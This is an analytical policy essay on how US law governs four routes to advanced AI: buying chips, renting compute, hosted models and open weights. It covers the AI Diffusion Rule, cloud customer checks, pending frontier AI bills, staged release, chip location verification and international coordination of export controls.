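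Released weights also lose some of their value over time, because a model that is among the best today may be ordinary in a year. A laboratory with chips, by contrast, can use them to train a newer model. The danger from an old model may not decline as quickly as its value, because a model that can help somebody make a weapon can still do so when better ones exist.

### Substitutes and complements

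For training a model, owning chips and renting them are the most nearly equivalent routes. The same chips give the same results either way, and Chinese companies' behaviour in Southeast Asia suggests that they found renting a good alternative. Renting is still the second choice for a company that worries about secrecy or suddenly losing access. A laboratory that loses both options can use Chinese chips or weaker foreign ones, but training will be slower and take more engineering work.

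Hosted and open-weight models can substitute for each other in many everyday uses, such as writing software or translating documents. A laboratory that can accept a model several months behind the best may even prefer to download one, because then no host can read its prompts or close its account. An open-weight model is a poor substitute for a hosted one when the newest model can do something older ones can't, or when the laboratory doesn't have the chips to run a large model itself.

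Chips and finished models are mostly complements. Weights are useless without chips to run them on, and serving a country takes many more chips than serving a research team. Companies can also train a model on one set of chips and run it on another. TechSpot reports that Chinese companies tend to train models on Nvidia's chips abroad and increasingly run the finished models on Chinese chips at home. A company that does this needs rented chips for training and its own chips for running the model.

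For the Chinese laboratory, an American ban on new open-weight releases would make little difference as long as Chinese companies keep publishing models of similar quality. Without its hosted accounts, it would lose the newest models and a source of training data. Losing access to both bought and rented American chips would probably hurt most, because it would limit how large a model the laboratory could train and how many people it could serve. The laboratory could still run a downloaded trillion-weight model for its own staff, which takes about eight H200s.

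## Should the law treat the four routes alike?

The United States has tried only once to cover chips, data centres and model weights in a single scheme. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, never enforced it, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. Even that rule set different requirements for each route, though all were meant to keep the training and storage of the most advanced models in places BIS considered secure.

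### How the AI Diffusion Rule fitted together

The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies based and located in the United States or 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany, could generally buy the most advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. For Macau and Country Group D:5, BIS kept its existing restrictions. Buyers everywhere else, from Poland to Malaysia, would have faced limits on quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security set these limits in TPP, which the table converts into H100s:

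| Buyer in the middle group | Limit in TPP | Roughly how many H100s |
|---|---:|---:|
| One buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| A whole country, under ordinary licences | 790 million in total for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| One validated company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

A government that gave Washington security assurances could get its country's limit doubled. Chips belonging to validated companies didn't count towards the limit. BIS set those companies' allowances to lag about a year behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

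Validated companies from the partner countries could build more widely, but could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside those countries, including no more than 7% in any single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

BIS dealt with rentals through the buyers' certificates. A German company using the exemption had to promise not to rent anyone based or located outside the partner countries enough computing power to train a model covered by ECCN 4E091, the entry for advanced closed weights. The control on weights stopped companies from training a model in a secure place and sending the file elsewhere. If BIS had left out either rule, a laboratory could have got around the limits on chips.

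BIS put no new restrictions on hosted models. It reasoned that people worldwide could use the best models through apps and programming interfaces while the weights stayed somewhere secure. Hosted access was therefore supposed to be the safe alternative to the other routes. Seventeen months later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two hosted models.

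The Diffusion Rule was looser than current law in one respect. The Chinese laboratory could probably have rented 1,000 H100s from the German company, because they would take nearly eight years to train a model covered by 4E091. Under the November 2026 rule, the same rental needs a licence because it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. But a large Polish data centre is better off now than under the Diffusion Rule.

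### Why it failed

Nvidia and Oracle, which both stood to lose sales, attacked the rule as soon as it appeared. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, complained that officials had drafted it in secret and that it would weaken American competitiveness. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that customers in the middle group would worry about whether they could keep getting American chips and might turn to Chinese suppliers.

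The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU, because only ten of the 27 member states were on the partner list. A Dutch company can normally sell a server to a Polish customer as easily as to a French one, but the rule would have counted the Polish sale towards a limit. When Commerce announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

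BIS had tried to soften the effect with exemptions for small orders and published allowances that companies could plan around. But it still asked friendly countries to accept limits on their own data centres because someone might divert chips to China. The Diffusion Rule covered more routes and more countries than earlier controls, so it gave more companies and governments a reason to oppose it.

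Nobody knows whether the rule would have worked, because it never applied in practice, but ByteDance's reported project in Malaysia suggests that it might have made a difference. The project involved about 36,000 B200s, with a combined TPP of around 1.3 billion. That is well over the 790 million that Malaysia could have received under ordinary licences, so the operator would probably have needed validated status. BIS could then have examined the operator before the chips arrived. After it dropped the rule, BIS had no comparable check on Malaysian data centres until November 2026.

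Later proposals mostly cover less ground. They fall into four broad groups:

| Proposal | Routes it mainly changes | Legal power it needs | Free-speech problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make cloud providers check customers | Renting chips | New statute or emergency powers; BIS can also attach conditions to chips | Small if providers report only facts |
| Regulate tested capability | Hosted models and weights | New statute | Serious if officials must approve publication |
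| Release models in stages | Weights | BIS's existing powers for research exceptions | None if voluntary; serious if compulsory |
| Verify chips and align national controls | Buying chips, and some renting | ECRA or new statute; other countries' own laws | Small, unless records reveal what people compute |

### Make cloud providers check their customers

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed "know your customer" rules for cloud companies, modeled on those for banks. Banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions, even though most customers are doing nothing wrong. Cloud companies would verify customers who rented more than a certain amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials would adjust the threshold as AI training changed, so that ordinary customers wouldn't face the checks.

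Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They gave providers four jobs: securing models and data, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing rules by cutting off access. Some of these jobs require the provider to know more than others. Recording who rented 1,000 chips is simple, but checking what a customer trained on them could require looking at the customer's code or data.

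Providers can rule out many customers without looking that closely. A customer who rents a thousand H100s for 90 days can perform only about 7.7 × 10^24 operations on them, even at full speed on 16-bit numbers. The provider can therefore tell from its billing records that this customer didn't perform 10^26 operations on its machines. It can't tell whether the customer also rented chips elsewhere. To catch a laboratory that split its training between five providers, somebody would have to collect the records from all five and work out that the accounts belonged to the same laboratory.

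This kind of rule has the strongest factual basis, because rented chips are a close substitute for owned ones in training. But it wouldn't cover a laboratory that owned its chips, and a foreign provider might ignore it unless BIS made the checks a condition of supplying chips.

Congress could require the checks by statute. Commerce relied on emergency powers for its unfinished 2024 proposal, and a full licensing system for rentals would have a stronger legal basis under the Remote Access Security Act. Requiring a provider to report only a customer's name, owner and number of chips would probably raise few First Amendment problems. A customer would have a stronger objection if the provider also had to describe the customer's research.

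### Regulate what a model can do

Three proposals in Congress would apply to advanced models whether a company hosts them or releases their weights. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a briefing from the AI newsletter Transformer, describe a common structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and when the government has to approve a release:

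| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval required | Model must meet government standards |
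| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The draft SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. CAISI, Commerce's testing body, could require a developer to limit how fast its capabilities grew and to keep a certain level of human oversight. Export law has no equivalent powers, because an American company that uses its own model in California hasn't exported anything.

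Rules like these avoid the question of whether a prompt is an export. Their sponsors would rely on Congress's power over commerce. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives its purpose as oversight of AI development and deployment "in interstate and foreign commerce". The government wouldn't have to stretch the definition of a release or cite a rule on military intelligence to stop a dangerous hosted model.

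According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the July text would also have made its emergency procedure the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

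Anthropic had none of these protections in June. Even with them, officials could have tried to send a similar letter by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter cited diversion to military intelligence, and a later Secretary could argue that the emergency procedure didn't cover that kind of risk. To prevent another such letter, Congress would have to say how the new procedure affected BIS's power to send is-informed letters.

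A rule about capability also needs a way to decide which models to test. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, reports that the June 2026 draft behind the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that number. The draft's capability tests could therefore have missed some of the best models in the world. A short preliminary test for every large developer's new models would fix this, though companies would have to take part before they knew whether the law covered them.

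Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan and four other members on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That version would have barred states from adding certain new obligations on frontier developers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's November revision instead sets a minimum that states can exceed. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves. Obernolte's name isn't formally on the new version.

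Some groups would consider the revised bill too weak. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for mandatory, independent evaluations and for binding standards set by the government, not by AI companies. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to meeting these demands. It would include civil penalties as well as emergency powers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). But most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

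The industry hasn't always opposed licensing models. OpenAI openly advocated it around the time of the first international AI safety summit in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS sees signs of agreement since then on a milder approach, in which companies write and publish safety frameworks.

The First Amendment affects the three bills differently. MONITOR's approval requirement would be vulnerable if it applied to published weights, since a researcher could argue that it requires a licence to publish. FRONTIER's July emergency procedure would be easier to defend because the government would carry the burden of proof and a court could review the order promptly. Even a requirement to publish a safety framework might raise a compelled-speech claim. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made online companies write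 reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. Requiring a framework about a company's own testing is easier to defend, but a developer might object to having to give its opinion on catastrophic risks.

Even if the law applied the same test to hosted and open models, the government would have less power over open ones, because an emergency order can't recall downloaded weights. A law that relied on approval before release would work for both, but it would delay hosted models that the government could stop after release.

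The bills might delay or prevent the Chinese laboratory's access to a new American model. They wouldn't stop the laboratory from downloading a Chinese model, and they don't address how many chips it can buy or rent.

### Release models in stages

*Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law-review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, argues that lawmakers are wrong to divide AI into open and closed systems. It splits an AI system into eight parts, including computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and the people who build it. A developer can open each part to a different degree, for example by publishing its test records and source code while keeping its training data and weights private.

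Policymakers often mistakenly call a model open because its weights are available, even if nobody outside the company can examine the training data or methods. Nobel and colleagues' approach corrects this mistake, which they find in the EU's AI Act and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. They also think it makes a complete ban seem more reasonable than it should, because worried lawmakers who see only two options, open and closed, may choose closed.

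Access to the weights can also come in stages. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman described a range of options, from keeping a system entirely private, through hosted access and programming interfaces, to letting people download it. In between, a developer could let approved researchers study the weights on its own computers, or give copies to a few universities under contract. Anthropic similarly limited its Mythos model to trusted partners, though they didn't receive the weights.

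Staged release would let defenders find and fix software flaws before everyone could use a model to exploit them. Commey's comparison of policies gives this approach some support. The reasoning is sound if defenders can act quickly, but a month's head start won't help a hospital much if it takes a year to update its computers.

A developer can release weights gradually by choosing the first 50 recipients, but if one of them posts the file, anyone can get it. Keeping other parts private won't necessarily help, since someone with the weights and the software to run them doesn't need the training data. Releasing in stages is most useful while the weights remain on the developer's computers, or when a leak wouldn't be a disaster.

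Export controls can also make limited release of model weights harder than full publication. If BIS reintroduced a control like 4E091, a cautious developer would have to apply for licences to share weights with foreign universities, while a less cautious one could publish them without a licence.

BIS could fix this by writing a licence exception under ECRA for sharing weights with approved research institutions. The exception itself wouldn't restrict anyone's speech, but if the government barred developers from sharing weights more widely, it would face the same First Amendment objections as it would if it required a licence to publish. This limit would be somewhat easier to defend than a complete ban, because researchers could still study the weights, but a university left off the list could sue.

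### Build checks into chips

Chips could provide some of the information that officials can't get from sellers and cloud companies. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of IAPS described one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies using a secret key that no other machine has. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time the reply takes sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

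Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be just across the border in Malaysia. A reply from there can arrive within a couple of milliseconds. If a smuggler has taken the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the round trip is about 5,200 kilometres, which takes at least 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. The smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so the chip can't appear closer than it is.

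A location check would help to enforce rules on bought chips, but it would not stop a Chinese laboratory from renting a chip that stays in Malaysia, because the chip is where it should be. The Chip Security Act, one of the measures in the defence bill, would therefore leave most of the remote-access problem to other rules.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how people use chips. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. If a fingerprint didn't match any run the developer had declared, the inspectors would know the developer had hidden something. They could also repeat a small part of the training to check that the record was genuine.

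Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a company secretly used 10% of its chips for a banned training run, the chance that a random sample of 30 would miss all of them is 0.9^30, or about 4%. This assumes the chips saved their fingerprints properly and the inspectors could reach them. Inspections would be hard to arrange in a Chinese data centre without Beijing's cooperation. Chips already sold may also lack the necessary features.

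BIS could make such features a condition of chip licences under ECRA, and Congress could require them more widely. Chips aren't speech, so the First Amendment would rarely be a problem, although a customer might object if inspectors could see what it was researching. Keeping foreign buyers' trust may be harder. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. A location check needn't let anyone switch off a chip, but foreign buyers may doubt that an American company would only check location.

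### Align controls among countries

Countries could also agree on shared rules, so that a laboratory denied chips in one country couldn't get them in another. This has worked best when only a few countries make the product. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of some advanced chipmaking machines after the United States pressed them to. Their cooperation mattered because very few companies elsewhere could make comparable machines.

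Rented computing power is harder to control, since many countries have or want data centres, and some, like Malaysia, benefit from foreign investment in them. Released weights are harder still, because even if American allies all agreed not to publish a certain kind of model, some of the best open-weight models come from China, whose draft rules would give first open releases an automatic licence.

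Each government would also need domestic law that lets it keep an international promise. Such a promise wouldn't give BIS a power that Congress had withheld or override the First Amendment. Countries could more easily agree to share information about suspicious buyers and cloud customers, because they wouldn't all need the same licence rules.

### The case for separate rules

The strongest practical reason to keep separate rules is that governments need to act at different times. They can wait for evidence about a rented account or a hosted model because the provider can still close it, but they need to decide on chips and weights before delivery. A single rule would either delay access that the provider could later withdraw or let officials intervene too late.

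Constitutional law is another reason for separate rules. BIS can presume that it will deny a chip licence unless the exporter persuades it otherwise. Using that procedure for published weights would be very risky constitutionally. Congress could instead write one procedure for both that is strict enough to govern limits on speech, with short deadlines and the burden of proof on the government. BIS would then have to defend ordinary chip refusals under that procedure, which would help exporters but make the controls slower and more expensive to run.

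Regulating each route also burdens different people. Chip licensing mostly affects large companies with compliance departments, while requiring a licence to publish weights could stop a university from sharing its research. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues warned in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2024) that rules written for AI in general can burden open developers more than closed ones. The SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended actions could have this effect, because the host of a model can see misuse and update the safeguards, while the developer of a downloaded model may be liable for something it had no way to notice.

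Open release also helps small companies and researchers compete with the largest developers. Nobel and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well as leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for difficult hospital cases. A hospital could run it without sending patients' records to another company. But Nobel and colleagues warn that large technology companies can use openness to strengthen their own position, so the benefit to competition isn't guaranteed.

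In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them. Supporters of open release often say that regulators should look at "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other models or a search engine. By that standard, the first open model able to do something dangerous would be a strong candidate for restriction. The agency's recommendation doesn't settle what to do about such a model, and if officials waited for evidence from its release, they couldn't then take the weights back.

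Supporters of consistent treatment have a good reply about chips, because separate rules for buying and renting them gave Chinese companies a reason to move their training to Southeast Asia. The November rule already narrows that difference by taking into account where customers are headquartered. Extending the rule to data centres in the United States would go further, without requiring Congress to treat weights or prompts the same way.

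They can also point out that no official sees everything a laboratory obtains. A laboratory might rent 750 H100s from each of two providers, collect answers from a hosted model through several accounts, and train a downloaded model on those answers. Each transaction could look unimportant by itself. Agencies could see more by combining records from chip sellers, cloud providers and model hosts, while keeping different rules on what each may supply. Downloads would remain mostly invisible to them, since people can copy weights from one another.

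Reversibility weighs against keeping American law as it is. If governments should be most careful about access they can't take back, they should probably be stricter about releasing the most dangerous weights than about letting hosted models answer prompts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did the opposite, restricting two hosted models while leaving open-weight models alone. The best defence of leaving weights unrestricted has to rest on free speech, research and competition, because reversibility favours hosted models.
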